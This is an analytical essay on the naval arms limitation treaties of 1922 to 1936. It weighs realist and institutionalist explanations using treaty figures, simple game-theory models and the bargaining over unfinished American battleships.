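# Realist and Institutionalist Explanations of Interwar Naval Arms Control

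## The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936

Between 1922 and 1936 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their navies by treaty. Their delegates met in Washington in the winter of 1921–22 and agreed to cap their fleets of battleships. At later conferences, in Geneva in 1927 and in London in 1930 and 1935–36, delegates tried to limit smaller warships too and to preserve the overall arrangement. Historians call these agreements, together with the accompanying treaties on the Pacific and China, the Washington system. The naval limits of 1922 ended on 31 December 1936, two years after Japan gave notice that it was leaving and less than five years before Japanese aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor.

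Realists argue that the treaties failed because arms control fails. They hold that power and conflicting interests decide what states do, so treaties reflect the relations between states and rarely change them. On their reading, the democracies restricted their own navies, and Japan left once the limits obstructed its aims. Institutionalists hold that agreements can change what states do by supplying information, rules and repeated dealings. They read the same years as a decade or more of working cooperation, which ended when Japan came to want things that no naval treaty could give it.

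The treaties' reputation has changed greatly. O'Brien (2017), in *The Washington Treaty era, 1919–1936*, recalls that President Warren Harding, the host in 1922, welcomed a "new and better epoch in human affairs", and that later critics blamed the treaties for encouraging the dictators and for delaying British and American rebuilding until it was too late. O'Brien is less critical, judging the treaties useful but limited exercises in restraint that could not resist aggression by themselves. Andrade (1966), in *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937*, concluded that the deeper the antagonism between nations, the less likely they were to agree on disarmament, which resembles the realist view. But Andrade also concluded that the treaties governments did sign generally made the United States safer, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that they disarmed it.

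Realists and institutionalists can both explain Japan's exit, so the exit alone cannot show which explanation is right. The evidence that might do so comes mostly from the years before: what each government gave up, what it built, whether it cheated, and what had changed in Tokyo by 1934. Scholars and policymakers returned to that record during the Cold War, when American and Soviet negotiators were discussing nuclear weapons, and the same two explanations are now relevant to proposals for limits between rival AI powers.

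### The five powers

Britain came out of the First World War with the largest navy in the world, but the United States had the money and the shipyards to overtake it. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022) describes a 1919 proposal by President Woodrow Wilson to add more than fifty first-line ships, enough to overtake the British fleet. Japan, the third naval power, had also kept building after the armistice, and the peace settlement had given it former German islands in the Pacific. France and Italy were far behind. Both had extensive war damage to repair and little money for new warships.

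None of the five powers wanted to pay for another naval arms race. In the United States, the wartime boom had turned into a deep recession, and in 1920 voters rejected Wilson's party and elected Harding, who took up arms limitation as a popular cause. British governments faced similar pressure over spending. Japan was short of raw materials and in chronic economic difficulty.

The United States, Britain and France were democracies throughout the period. Britain signed together with Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Africa and India, which is why the treaties refer to the British Empire. Italy was a parliamentary monarchy when its delegates signed in February 1922, but Benito Mussolini took office that October, and his government completed ratification in August 1923.

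Japan's politics changed more slowly, but the change matters more to this dispute. Japan was a constitutional monarchy with an elected lower house, and in 1921 moderates in Tokyo accepted naval limits partly because a race would have burdened the economy. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, led the delegation to Washington. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, the Depression later hit Japan especially hard, military officers assassinated several politicians they thought too weak, and a military-dominated government removed the treaty's supporters from influential posts. Within the navy, a treaty faction that accepted lower limits than those of the United States and Britain lost ground to a fleet faction that rejected them. By the time Japan gave notice in 1934, it had a different kind of government from the one that signed in 1922.

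### What the 1922 treaty limited

The central agreement was the Five-Power Treaty of 6 February 1922, which mainly concerned capital ships, the largest gun-armed warships of the day. These were battleships and battlecruisers (ships with battleship guns, usually faster and more lightly armoured). The official British text, HM Stationery Office's *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), defines a new capital ship as any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaces more than 10,000 tons or carries a gun with a calibre (bore width) of more than 8 inches.

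To limit ships by weight, the negotiators needed a standard way to measure it. Navies state a ship's size as displacement, the weight of water it pushes aside, which equals the ship's own weight and so varies with what is on board. The treaty therefore uses standard displacement, which is the weight of the ship complete, manned and ready for sea, with ammunition, provisions and fresh water for the crew, but without fuel or reserve feed water (the spare water for its boilers). The ton is the British one of 2,240 pounds. Because fuel was excluded, a navy that needed to cross the Pacific could load its ships with oil without using up its tonnage allowance. Existing ships kept the ratings that each country had already given them, so the fleet totals for 1922 are not strictly comparable.

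The treaty is best known for fixing the ratio between national totals. For capital ships, the ratio was 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan, with France and Italy at about 1.67 each.

| Power | Capital ships: total tonnage limit | Ratio | Aircraft carriers: total tonnage limit | Capital ships on the 1922 list |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 | 18 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 | 22 |
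| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 81,000 | 10 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 | 10 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 | 10 |

These quantitative limits cap how much a navy may have in total. The treaty also sets qualitative limits on individual ships. No capital ship may exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches. A total of 525,000 tons allows exactly fifteen ships of the largest permitted size, 315,000 tons allows nine, and 175,000 tons allows five. The replacement schedules bring the American and British fleets to fifteen ships each and the Japanese fleet to nine by 1942.

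The totals governed replacement tonnage, and the fleets of 1922 did not yet match them. The American edition of the text, Foreign Relations of the United States' *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy* (1922), lists 500,650 tons of American capital ships, 580,450 tons of British and 301,320 tons of Japanese. The United States could finish two more ships and discard two old ones, which would bring it to 525,850 tons. Britain could build two new ships and discard four, which would bring it down to 558,950. Some later accounts, including Somogyi and Blanton's, put the limits at 500,000 and 300,000 tons. Those figures are close to the American and Japanese tonnages listed in 1922, but they are not the treaty limits.

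Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, had opened the conference by offering to scrap ships already under construction. The final text required the three largest navies to dispose of every capital ship, finished or under construction, that was not on the agreed lists or among the few stated exceptions. It also imposed a building holiday, which barred every power from laying down new capital ships until 12 November 1931, apart from the two British ships and some replacements that France and Italy could begin from 1927.

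Aircraft carriers, then an experimental type, had their own totals and a limit of 27,000 tons per ship, though each power could build two of up to 33,000 tons and could use the hulls of condemned capital ships for them. A navy could build as many smaller warships as it liked, provided that each displaced no more than 10,000 tons and carried guns of no more than 8 inches. These were chiefly cruisers, the middle-sized ships that scouted for the fleet and protected or raided trade, along with destroyers and submarines. The lack of a limit on their numbers was a large gap, and most of the bargaining over the next eight years was about closing it. When France ratified the treaty, it declared that the ratios did not express the relative importance of the powers' maritime interests and could not be extended to other types of ship.

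The treaty limited bases as well as ships. In Article XIX the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to build no new fortifications or naval bases, and to add no repair facilities or coast defences, in specified Pacific territories. For the United States the freeze covered the Philippines and Guam but not Hawaii. For Britain it covered Hong Kong and island possessions east of 110 degrees east, which left Singapore free. For Japan it covered outlying groups such as the Kuriles, the Bonins and Formosa (now Taiwan), but not the home islands. A fleet that fights far from its dry docks is weaker than its tonnage suggests, so the freeze helped Japan considerably in its own waters, and the 5:5:3 ratio is misleading without it. The National WWII Museum describes the freeze as what Japan received in return for the lower ratio.

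The Washington Naval Treaty gave its parties a lawful way out, in addition to its clauses on notification and consultation. It was to run until at least 31 December 1936. If no party gave notice two years before that date, it would continue until two years after one did. Notice from one government would end the treaty for all five, and all five then had to meet in conference within a year. Japan abrogated the treaty, meaning that it lawfully announced it was ending it, which is quite different from breaking a treaty while it is in force.

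Two political agreements accompanied the naval treaty. In the Four-Power Treaty, the United States, Britain, Japan and France promised to respect one another's island possessions in the Pacific and to confer over disputes. The treaty's ratification ended the Anglo-Japanese alliance. In the Nine-Power Treaty, all the governments at the conference agreed to respect China's territorial integrity and to keep its markets open to every country's trade. 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021) describes the conference as an attempt to create a new order in the Asia-Pacific.

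### From Washington to the expiry of 1936

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1921 – February 1922 | Washington conference: the Five-Power, Four-Power and Nine-Power treaties |
| June – August 1927 | Geneva conference: the United States, Britain and Japan fail to agree on cruisers |
| April 1930 | First London treaty: limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines for the same three powers |
| September 1931 | The Japanese army begins its seizure of Manchuria, in north-eastern China |
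| 29 December 1934 | Japan gives notice that it is ending the Five-Power Treaty |
| 18 June 1935 | Anglo-German agreement: Germany may build up to 35 per cent of British naval strength |
| December 1935 – March 1936 | Second London conference: Japan walks out; the United States, Britain and France sign a treaty without total tonnages |
| 31 December 1936 | The 1922 treaty and almost all of the 1930 treaty expire |

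France and Italy refused to take part at Geneva, so only three powers negotiated there (U.S. Department of State, *Three-Power Conference at Geneva for the Limitation of Naval Armament*). The talks broke down between the United States and Britain, the two powers least likely to fight each other. According to *The Road to the 1930 London Naval Conference*, the immediate cause was that the United States failed to win concessions from Britain on cruisers, and the governments concluded that technical specialists should only advise at any later conference.

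In London in 1930, three of the five powers succeeded in agreeing limits on the smaller types of warship. The treaty text, in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extends the holiday in capital ships to the end of 1936, again with an exception for France and Italy, and sets total tonnages for the smaller types. Japan received 108,400 tons of cruisers with the heavier guns against 180,000 for the United States, or about 60 per cent. It received about 70 per cent in light cruisers and destroyers, and in submarines all three powers had the same 52,700 tons. Japan's total allowance in these classes was 367,050 tons against 526,200, a little under 70 per cent. The 5:5:3 ratio therefore never applied to whole fleets, and any assessment of how unfair the system was to Japan depends on the type of ship.

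France and Italy signed the 1930 treaty but did not join the part that set these totals. That left the other three exposed to building they could not control, so they added an escalator clause. A party that judged its security materially affected by an outsider's new ships could exceed its limit after notifying the others, who could then increase in proportion.

Japan's seizure of Manchuria went against its promise in the Nine-Power Treaty to respect China's territory, but it broke no naval limit. The political half of the Washington system was thus in trouble more than three years before Japan acted to end the naval half. Japan followed the required procedure, giving notice two days before the deadline for ending the naval treaty in 1936. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito, the ambassador in Washington, explained that his government wanted to end the ratio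 system and had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but was acting alone because none would. He denied that Japan intended to expand its navy. In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, the secretary of state, Hull (1934), accepted that any nation may decline to renew a treaty, expressed regret, and pointed out that the limits still bound everyone for two more years.

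During those two years Britain made a separate agreement with Germany, which had never belonged to the Washington system and whose navy the Treaty of Versailles had cut to a small force. Talks opened on 4 June 1935 and the two governments exchanged notes on 18 June, according to the U.S. Department of State's *The Anglo-German Naval Agreement, June 18, 1935*. In the Foreign Office's *Note from the UK Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs* (1935), Britain accepted a German fleet of up to 35 per cent of the British Commonwealth's total naval tonnage. The ordinary limit for submarines was 45 per cent, but Germany reserved the right to go up to parity after notice and discussion.

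The last conference opened in London in December 1935. Japan left in January, and Italy, then under League of Nations sanctions for invading Ethiopia, did not sign. The treaty of 25 March 1936, printed in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, kept the 35,000-ton limit on capital ships and lowered the gun limit to 14 inches, with a return to 16 if any of the five Washington powers failed to agree to the lower figure by April 1937. It was to run until the end of 1942 and limited only the size and guns of each ship. The ratio, the limits on total tonnage and the freeze on Pacific bases ended when the older treaties expired on 31 December 1936.

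## What realists and institutionalists claim about arms control

*Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a study by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency of the agreements made between the world wars, concluded that they offer precedent for nearly any sophisticated argument. The best way to avoid fitting the treaties to a preferred argument is to state beforehand what the realist and institutionalist accounts each claim and rule out.

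Much of the disagreement is about why states arm. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis's remark that if arms control is supposed to make war less likely, a theory of arms control has to rest on a theory of what causes war. If wars happen because some governments want things they can get only by force, limiting their battleships does not remove the cause. But if governments often arm because they fear each other's arms, an agreement that limits those arms and lets each side check on the other removes part of the cause. Neither school denies that both kinds of war occur, but they disagree about how often fear is the cause and whether an agreement can do much to relieve it.

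### Gray's paradox

The strategist Colin Gray (1992), in *House of Cards*, argued that arms control has never worked because it never can. The core of the argument is what Gray called the arms control paradox, which goes roughly like this:

1. Governments arm heavily when they want to fight or think they may have to.
2. A limit matters only if it holds back a government that would otherwise have armed for war.
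3. The more a government wants to fight, the less willing it is to accept such a limit.
4. Governments on good terms will accept limits, but they were unlikely to fight anyway.

Realists argue that an arms treaty is either impossible or unimportant, a phrase that echoes the columnist George Will. Bauer summarizes this view in *Post-Cold War Control of Conventional Arms* as the claim that arms control is impossible when states need it and unnecessary when they can have it. Gray drew on the naval treaties and on the American and Soviet nuclear negotiations from 1969 onwards, and concluded that the success or failure of arms control had only ever reflected how good or bad relations between the states were.

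Later events fit this fairly well. In a 2021 brief for CSBA, an American defence think tank, Eric Edelman wrote that Washington and Moscow cut their nuclear forces easily once the Soviet collapse had ended their ideological rivalry. In 2002 they agreed on 1,700 to 2,200 warheads each. Relations declined steeply after 2003, and several agreements then broke down, though Edelman also blames Russian violations and the growth of missile forces in countries outside the treaties.

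But this correlation does not show whether good relations lead to treaties or the reverse. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, arms restraint can itself improve political relations, which then makes further restraint easier. If so, treaties and good relations would still appear together, as Gray found.

The paradox also describes two extremes. A government set on war will refuse limits that would stop it, and friendly governments have little need for limits. Most rivals are somewhere in between. Each would fight over some things but would rather not, and cannot tell how far the other would go. The four premises do not show that limits are impossible or useless for such rivals.

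Arms control can also matter for reasons other than preventing war. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency study found that economic self-interest had been at least as strong a motive for naval limits as the desire for peace. A treaty between two powers that would never have fought may still save both of them a great deal of money.

### Mearsheimer on power and relative gains

In *The False Promise of International Institutions*, John Mearsheimer (1994) reached a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone wants to fight. He starts from five assumptions. No authority stands above states. Every state has some capacity to hurt the others. No state can be certain of another's intentions, which may change quickly. States want above all to survive, and they think strategically about how to do it. None of these assumptions alone makes states aggressive, but Mearsheimer argues that together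 they give every state reason to fear the others and to seek as much relative power as it can get.

Even rival states can cooperate in a realist world. Mearsheimer cites the Cold War arms agreements, which roughly matched the distribution of power and satisfied both sides' concerns about cheating. His position is milder than Gray's. He accepts that rivals can sign treaties and even keep them, but argues that the balance of power explains their behavior and that treaties largely reflect that balance.

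Arms control agreements are hard to reach and harder to sustain, partly because each side fears that the other will cheat. That fear is worse with weapons than with trade, since a state that cheats on arms might win a war before its victim can respond. States also worry about relative gains, or whether the other side gets more from an agreement than they do. The capital ship limits of 1922 show how both equal and proportional cuts can give one side grounds for complaint. Had the United States, Britain and Japan each given up another 100,000 tons, Japan would have dropped from 60 per cent of the American limit to about 51 per cent (215,000 tons against 425,000). Proportional cuts would have kept the ratio, but the larger navies would have given up more ships.

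Mearsheimer defines an institution as a set of rules on how states should cooperate and compete, so the naval treaties count as institutions even though they had no permanent staff or headquarters. He concludes that institutions have minimal influence on what states do.

In *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, Keohane and Martin (1995) replied that realists of this kind generalise without saying when their generalisations hold. Mearsheimer writes that every state would like to be the strongest military power in the system. Keohane and Martin point out that the United States between the wars could reasonably have expected to become the strongest, yet did not try. The objection seems fair for the naval record, because in 1922 the Americans accepted equality with Britain when they could have overtaken it. A realist can answer that American voters would not have paid for the ships, but that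 explanation relies on domestic politics, which the five assumptions leave out.

### Doing nothing and doing harm

Realists complain that arms control treaties have no effect and that they are dangerous, often making both complaints together. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute, restates Gray's view that arms control must fail between hostile powers, then adds that the US government, anxious to protect the negotiating process, is slow to act on an opponent's violations and goes on honouring agreements for too long. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, traces the problem to a "culturally egotistical" belief that opponents share American goals.

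The complaints that a treaty had no effect and that it did harm cannot both be true in the same respect, because a treaty does harm only by changing what somebody does. If a limit made no difference to how many ships the United States built, it cannot have left the country short of ships.

A realist can combine the two by considering each party separately. Perhaps the treaty held down American building but did not change Japan's aims. This is the thesis that limits restrain democracies more than their rivals. The argument is coherent, but a realist who makes it concedes that a treaty can restrain a great power for years without a higher authority to enforce it, which is close to what institutionalists argue. The realist then has to explain why some governments feel bound and others do not, and the explanation will probably involve voters and budgets more than the balance of power.

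The complaints also require different evidence. If the treaties did nothing, the navies of the 1930s should look much as they would have without them. To show that the treaties did harm, a critic has to establish that the United States and Britain would otherwise have built more ships, and early enough for the extra ships to matter.

### Fear, information and repeated dealings

Institutionalists such as Keohane and Martin agree with realists that states are self-interested, that no higher authority enforces agreements between them, and that governments will not cooperate where they see no benefit. But they argue that when states have a common interest and also have reason to distrust each other, rules can determine whether they act on that interest.

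Distrust can arise even between states that want nothing from each other. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explains that this is because many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. In one of his main examples, Britain needed a fleet big enough to keep its sea lanes open, but any fleet that big could also raid another country's coast or cut off its trade. Ramsay MacDonald, explaining British naval policy to the Japanese between the wars, said that nobody wanted Japan to be insecure. Jervis replies that the problem was the consequences of British policy, not British wishes. The United States and Japan faced an even harder problem, because once the Americans had conquered the Philippines, neither country could protect its own territories without weakening the other's defences.

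Jervis spends most of the article on what makes a security dilemma mild or severe. States cooperate more readily when they can survive being cheated, because they can afford to wait and see. Inspection helps because it gives warning, and breaking one large bargain into a series of small ones helps because neither side can lose much at any step. If defence is easier than attack, or if defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, a state can protect itself without alarming its neighbours as much. The 1922 freeze on Pacific bases helped in this way because it favoured the defender.

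Jervis also thinks peace is more likely where states value the existing order for its own sake, since they then restrain their ambitions and have less reason to fear one another. Political scientists use the term security regime for rules and expectations that lead states to restrain themselves in the belief that others will do the same, even when restraint is against their short-run interest. The usual example is the Concert of Europe, the system of consultation among the great powers after the Napoleonic Wars. Realists would deny that the Washington system was ever a security regime and would call it a bargain that suited its members for a while.

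Keohane and Martin put most of the weight on information. A government that knows little about a rival has to plan for the worst, and so it takes precautions that it would skip if it knew more. Greece and Turkey concluded a naval agreement in 1930 that consisted of little else but information. As the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency study recounts, their ships and coastlines were too different for any ratio, so they simply promised each other six months' notice before ordering or laying down a warship. (Openness has a cost as well, since facts that reassure a cautious rival may help an aggressive one.)

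Rules also create repeated dealings, in which a state that cheats loses the benefits of later cooperation. And they can help governments settle on one bargain when several are possible and each side prefers a different one. Keohane and Martin think this partly answers the worry about relative gains, because a government that can see how an agreement divides the benefits has less reason to suspect it is losing out. They add that relative gains matter less when more than two states are involved. It is unclear whether that helps in this case, because although five powers signed in 1922, the contest in the western Pacific was mainly between two of them.

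Mearsheimer later responded that none of this amounts to a rival theory. He argued that realism has absorbed institutionalism, because institutionalists now say that institutions work only in conjunction with power. Logan quotes this response with approval in *The (Perpetually) False Promise of International Institutions*. The argument has some merit, but a disagreement remains. Keohane and Martin hold that even if power and interests were the same, states with a treaty would behave differently from states without one.

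### The same treaty in three games

Simple games show more exactly where realists and institutionalists disagree. Two naval powers each choose between holding back and building, and each ranks the four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The letters are standard in game theory.

| Outcome for a state | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma | Deadlock |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both hold back (R) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
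| It builds while the other holds back (T) | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Both build (P) | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| It holds back while the other builds (S) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose that each pair of states is considering the same treaty, an equal cap on battleships that both can observe.

The stag hunt comes from a story in Rousseau, in which hunters will catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but each may chase a rabbit if he suspects that the others will. Both navies prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, so only doubt about each other can prevent it. If the numbers measure how much each outcome is worth, and not just its rank, a state does better to hold back when it thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to do so. A treaty that raises this estimate from 40 to 60 per cent is enough to prevent a race without threats. Jervis argued that reducing the harm to a state that holds back alone also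 helps. If that outcome were worth 1.5 instead of 1, a one-in-three chance that the other would hold back would be enough.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each navy does better by building, whatever the other does. Its payoff is 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the other builds. So both build and get 2, although they would have gotten 3 if both had held back. Signing a cap changes nothing if the two will meet only once, but it may change a great deal if they expect to keep dealing with each other.

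In Deadlock, by contrast, both navies prefer a race (a payoff of 3) to mutual restraint (a payoff of 2), so a cap that worked would leave both worse off. They will refuse to sign, or will sign only if the cap is too high to restrain either of them. Inspection does not help, because they are not building out of suspicion. One government with these preferences is enough to prevent an effective cap, however much the other wants restraint.

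Gray's paradox describes deadlock well, and Keohane and Martin would not expect cooperation there either. The schools differ over how often rivals are in deadlock. Preferences can also shift while a treaty is in force. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency study concluded that naval limits failed when a signatory put imperial ambition above saving money, as Japan did in the 1930s and as the Soviet Union did when it ended its naval agreement with Turkey in 1945. In the terms of the table, the cost of ships had made a race worse than mutual restraint, and ambition reversed that ranking. Institutionalists have no remedy for such a shift. Jervis says that leaders cannot bind their successors, and that even perfect inspection cannot guarantee that a state will not become aggressive later.

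Governments can misjudge which game they are playing, and either mistake does harm. Two states that only fear each other may start an arms race for no good reason. But Jervis also describes how the British, partly because of their views about the origins of the First World War, believed that Hitler's grievances were limited and legitimate. Their policy would have suited an insecure Germany that accepted the existing order, but it was disastrous with the Germany they faced.

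### How long cheating can stay hidden

Institutionalists have most to offer when states face a prisoner's dilemma, and some simple algebra shows how much. Let δ (delta) be the value a government places on a benefit one period from now, as a fraction of the value it places on the same benefit today. At δ = 0.9, a benefit next period is worth nine-tenths as much as one now. Suppose that cheating stays hidden for k periods, and that once the other side discovers it, both sides build in every later period.

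A state that keeps the treaty gets R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A state that cheats gets T for k periods and P from then on, which is worth [T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k]/(1 − δ). Keeping the treaty is at least as good when

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs in the table, the right-hand side is (4 − 3)/(4 − 2), or 1/2. At δ = 0.9, the left-hand side is about 0.53 for a lag of six periods and about 0.48 for seven, so cooperation survives only if the other side detects cheating within six periods. The margin is narrow because keeping the treaty is worth 30 in total, while cheating is worth 29.4 with a six-period lag and 30.4 with a seven-period lag.

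The tolerable lag shrinks sharply as the parties become less patient, from thirteen periods at δ = 0.95 to three at δ = 0.8. A government that expects to fall soon, or expects a war, will behave like an impatient one. The lag should also include the time the victim needs to respond, because a navy that discovers a hidden battleship still has to build ships to counter it. The calculation also assumes that the parties do not know when their dealings will end. As a known expiry date approaches, a cheat has less future cooperation to lose.

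The result also depends on the assumption that cheating never wins the contest outright. The formula assumes that the victim survives, notices the cheating and retaliates. If a hidden advantage could decide a war before then, the cheat might collect 4 in every later period, which is better than 3 in every period however patient the state is. Mearsheimer, drawing on the political scientist Charles Lipson, uses this point to explain why cooperation on arms is so much harder than cooperation on trade. The assumption is easier to accept for battleships, which are slow to build and difficult to hide, than for a weapon that could decide a war in a single attack.

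### What a good record of compliance proves

High compliance with a treaty is not necessarily evidence for institutionalism, because states may choose mainly treaties that are easy to keep. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) raised this problem in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, in response to scholars who had inferred that enforcement hardly matters because states generally comply with treaties that nobody enforces.

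Downs and colleagues explain this with a story about school orchestras. A school board member attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent. The two orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. She overlooks the possibility that the orchestra with fewer rehearsals picked easier music.

She needed a measure of difficulty. For treaties, Downs and colleagues propose depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties bring larger benefits, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits. In their worked example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. Sustaining a 5 per cent cut takes only the threat of two periods of retaliation, but even a threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about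 37 per cent. The same is true of the naval game. If a deeper treaty raised the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 3.5 but the reward for cheating from 4 to 6, the tolerable lag at δ = 0.9 would fall from six periods to four.

Several Cold War agreements look shallow by this measure. The 1972 interim agreement froze American land-based missile launchers at their existing number when the United States was not building new ones. The 1979 SALT II treaty allowed total nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Compliance with terms like these is weak evidence that treaties change behaviour.

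The argument only partly supports the realist view. Downs and colleagues say that deep cooperation needs a credible penalty, not that it is impossible, and they note that world trade rules acquired stronger penalties as they became more demanding.

They also treat the Washington treaty as an exception to the general pattern, since it was both unusually ambitious and often violated. But their list of violations includes the Japanese battleship *Yamato*, which Japan began only after the treaty had expired. The treaty's depth is also hard to judge, because scrapping half-built battleships was a less drastic departure from what a government would otherwise have done than it sounds if its legislature was about to stop paying for them.

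### Goldman's two strategies

The games take each state's preferences as given. Diplomats sometimes try to change those preferences by settling the dispute that makes the weapons worth having. In *Sunken Treaties*, Emily Goldman (1994) argues that states pursued two strategies of arms control at the interwar conferences. One combined limits on forces with a settlement of political conflicts, and the other set only technical limits. In Goldman's view, Cold War theorists focused so heavily on the superpowers and nuclear technology that they overlooked how arms control could reorder relations between states.

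The distinction fits the naval treaties well. The Washington powers tied their tonnage limits to political agreements on China and the Pacific, while the Geneva talks of 1927 and the 1936 treaty dealt only with ships. If Goldman is right, the Washington limits should have lasted as long as the political bargain did, and the purely technical agreements should have been fragile from the start.

Gray could claim all of this as support for his view. Perhaps the powers could settle their differences in 1922 because they had no strong reason to fight, and the ship limits were a by-product. To answer that, an institutionalist has to find restraint that the political settlement does not explain by itself. For example, a navy might have left ships unbuilt because it could see that its rivals were doing the same, or an alarm might have died down because a treaty provided the facts.

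All the accounts allow that a revisionist state may leave a treaty. They differ more on what happens while the treaty is in force, including underbuilding (building less than the treaty allows). The table gives a plain version of each account and lists the two realist complaints separately.

| | Realism: treaties do nothing | Realism: treaties do harm | Institutionalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | States that had little wish to fight or could not afford to build more | Status quo states that hope for peace, and revisionist states that expect the limits to hold others back | States that would lose by racing but do not trust each other to stop unaided |
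| Who builds to the limit | Any state that would have built that much anyway | Revisionist states, while democracies underbuild | States that see rivals building; underbuilding lasts while rivals visibly hold back |
| Who cheats | Any state that the limits seriously obstruct, though most limits are too loose for that | Revisionist states, while the others are slow to respond | States that expect to stay hidden for a long time or care little about future cooperation |
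| What the treaty changes | Very little; fleets follow power, money and hostility | The building of the states that take it seriously, but not the aims of an aggressor | Building, information and mutual fear, but not the aims of a state that prefers a race |
| How it ends | Relations worsen or power shifts, and the limits lapse | A revisionist state leaves when it is ready, and the others rearm too late | A member's aims change, or the members can no longer see or answer what others build |

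## Unfinished warships as bargaining chips

In November 1921 the United States had fifteen unfinished capital ships and could not be sure that Congress would pay to complete them. Three months later it had traded most of them for limits on the British and Japanese fleets. A bargaining chip is a weapon or building programme that a state can surrender, or threaten to complete, in order to win concessions, and these ships are among the best-known examples. Realists can fairly cite the exchange as evidence that power produced the treaty. But the United States had the same programme in 1919 and 1920 and secured no agreement with it, so the ships cannot be the whole explanation.

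### How an unfinished ship buys a concession

A government can trade an unfinished ship only if its rival thinks the ship might otherwise enter service and prefers the treaty on offer to a naval race. The government must also prefer some obtainable treaty to finishing the ship.

A warship's value as a bargaining chip depends on how much of it has been built. The battleship *West Virginia* was launched a week after the Washington conference opened. According to the Hokitika Guardian's *The Naval Ratio* (1921), it had already cost $15 million and needed another $10 million. The United States could credibly threaten to finish it, because most of the money had been spent, but would still save the remaining $10 million by giving it up. A ship that has only been planned poses very little threat. Scrapping a finished ship removes a much greater threat, but it saves only the running costs, and the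 government has to explain to its public why it is destroying a new battleship.

A hypothetical example shows how a threat can work even when it is probably empty. Suppose Japanese leaders expect a race to leave their fleet at 45 per cent of American strength if Congress pays for the ships, and at 90 per cent if it does not. They think there is a one-in-three chance that Congress will pay, so on average they expect 75 per cent. They would give up 15 percentage points to avoid the expense of a race, so any treaty that gives them at least 60 per cent is no worse for them than racing. American leaders who make the same guess about Congress also expect a Japanese fleet at 75 per cent, so they gain from any treaty below that figure, even before counting the money saved.

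In this example the Japanese settle, even though they think Congress will probably refuse to pay, because they cannot afford the naval race it would take to find out. A wide range of treaty ratios, from 60 to 75 per cent, would suit both sides. The actual American demand for 60 per cent and Japanese demand for 70 both fall within that range, and relative power does not determine which one prevails.

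### The 1916 programme and Hughes's offer

Congress authorised the American programme in August 1916, before the United States entered the First World War. Thomas Buckley counts 156 vessels in the programme, including sixteen capital ships, in Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994). The war then delayed the capital ships because the navy needed destroyers to protect convoys from German submarines. By the autumn of 1921 the shipyards had finished one capital ship, and the other fifteen were between 4 and 86 per cent complete.

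Hughes offered to scrap all fifteen unfinished American warships when he opened the conference on 12 November 1921. He said more than $330 million had already been spent on them, according to the printed record, Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921). He also named the British and Japanese ships he wanted scrapped, which the other delegations had not expected. The table shows what he proposed for each power, and its last column, from Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012), shows roughly what each gave up in the end.

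| Power | New ships to give up | Their tonnage when complete | Older ships to scrap | Their tonnage | Total proposed | Total under the treaty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| United States | 15 | 618,000 | 15 | 227,740 | 845,740 | 771,000 |
| British Empire | 4 | 172,000 | 19 | 411,375 | 583,375 | 591,000 |
| Japan | 7 | 289,100 | 10 | 159,828 | 448,928 | 415,000 |

Japan was also to abandon eight ships it had planned but not begun. Nearly three-quarters of the tonnage Hughes offered to give up was new. For Britain the share was under a third, because the British had plenty of old ships (some already scrapped) and had barely started on new ones.

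Whether this was a good bargain for the United States depends on what would have happened without it. The next table compares several possibilities, using the tonnages in Hughes's proposal, Buckley's estimate for 1928 and the treaty limits.

| Ships counted | United States | British Empire | Japan | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Modern ships that Hughes proposed to keep | 500,650 | 604,450 | 299,700 | 10 : 12.1 : 6.0 |
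| Those ships plus the new ones he proposed to scrap | 1,118,650 | 776,450 | 588,800 | 10 : 6.9 : 5.3 |
| All three building programmes complete, 1928 | – | – | – | 10 : 11 : 9 |
| Treaty limits | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 10 : 10 : 6 |

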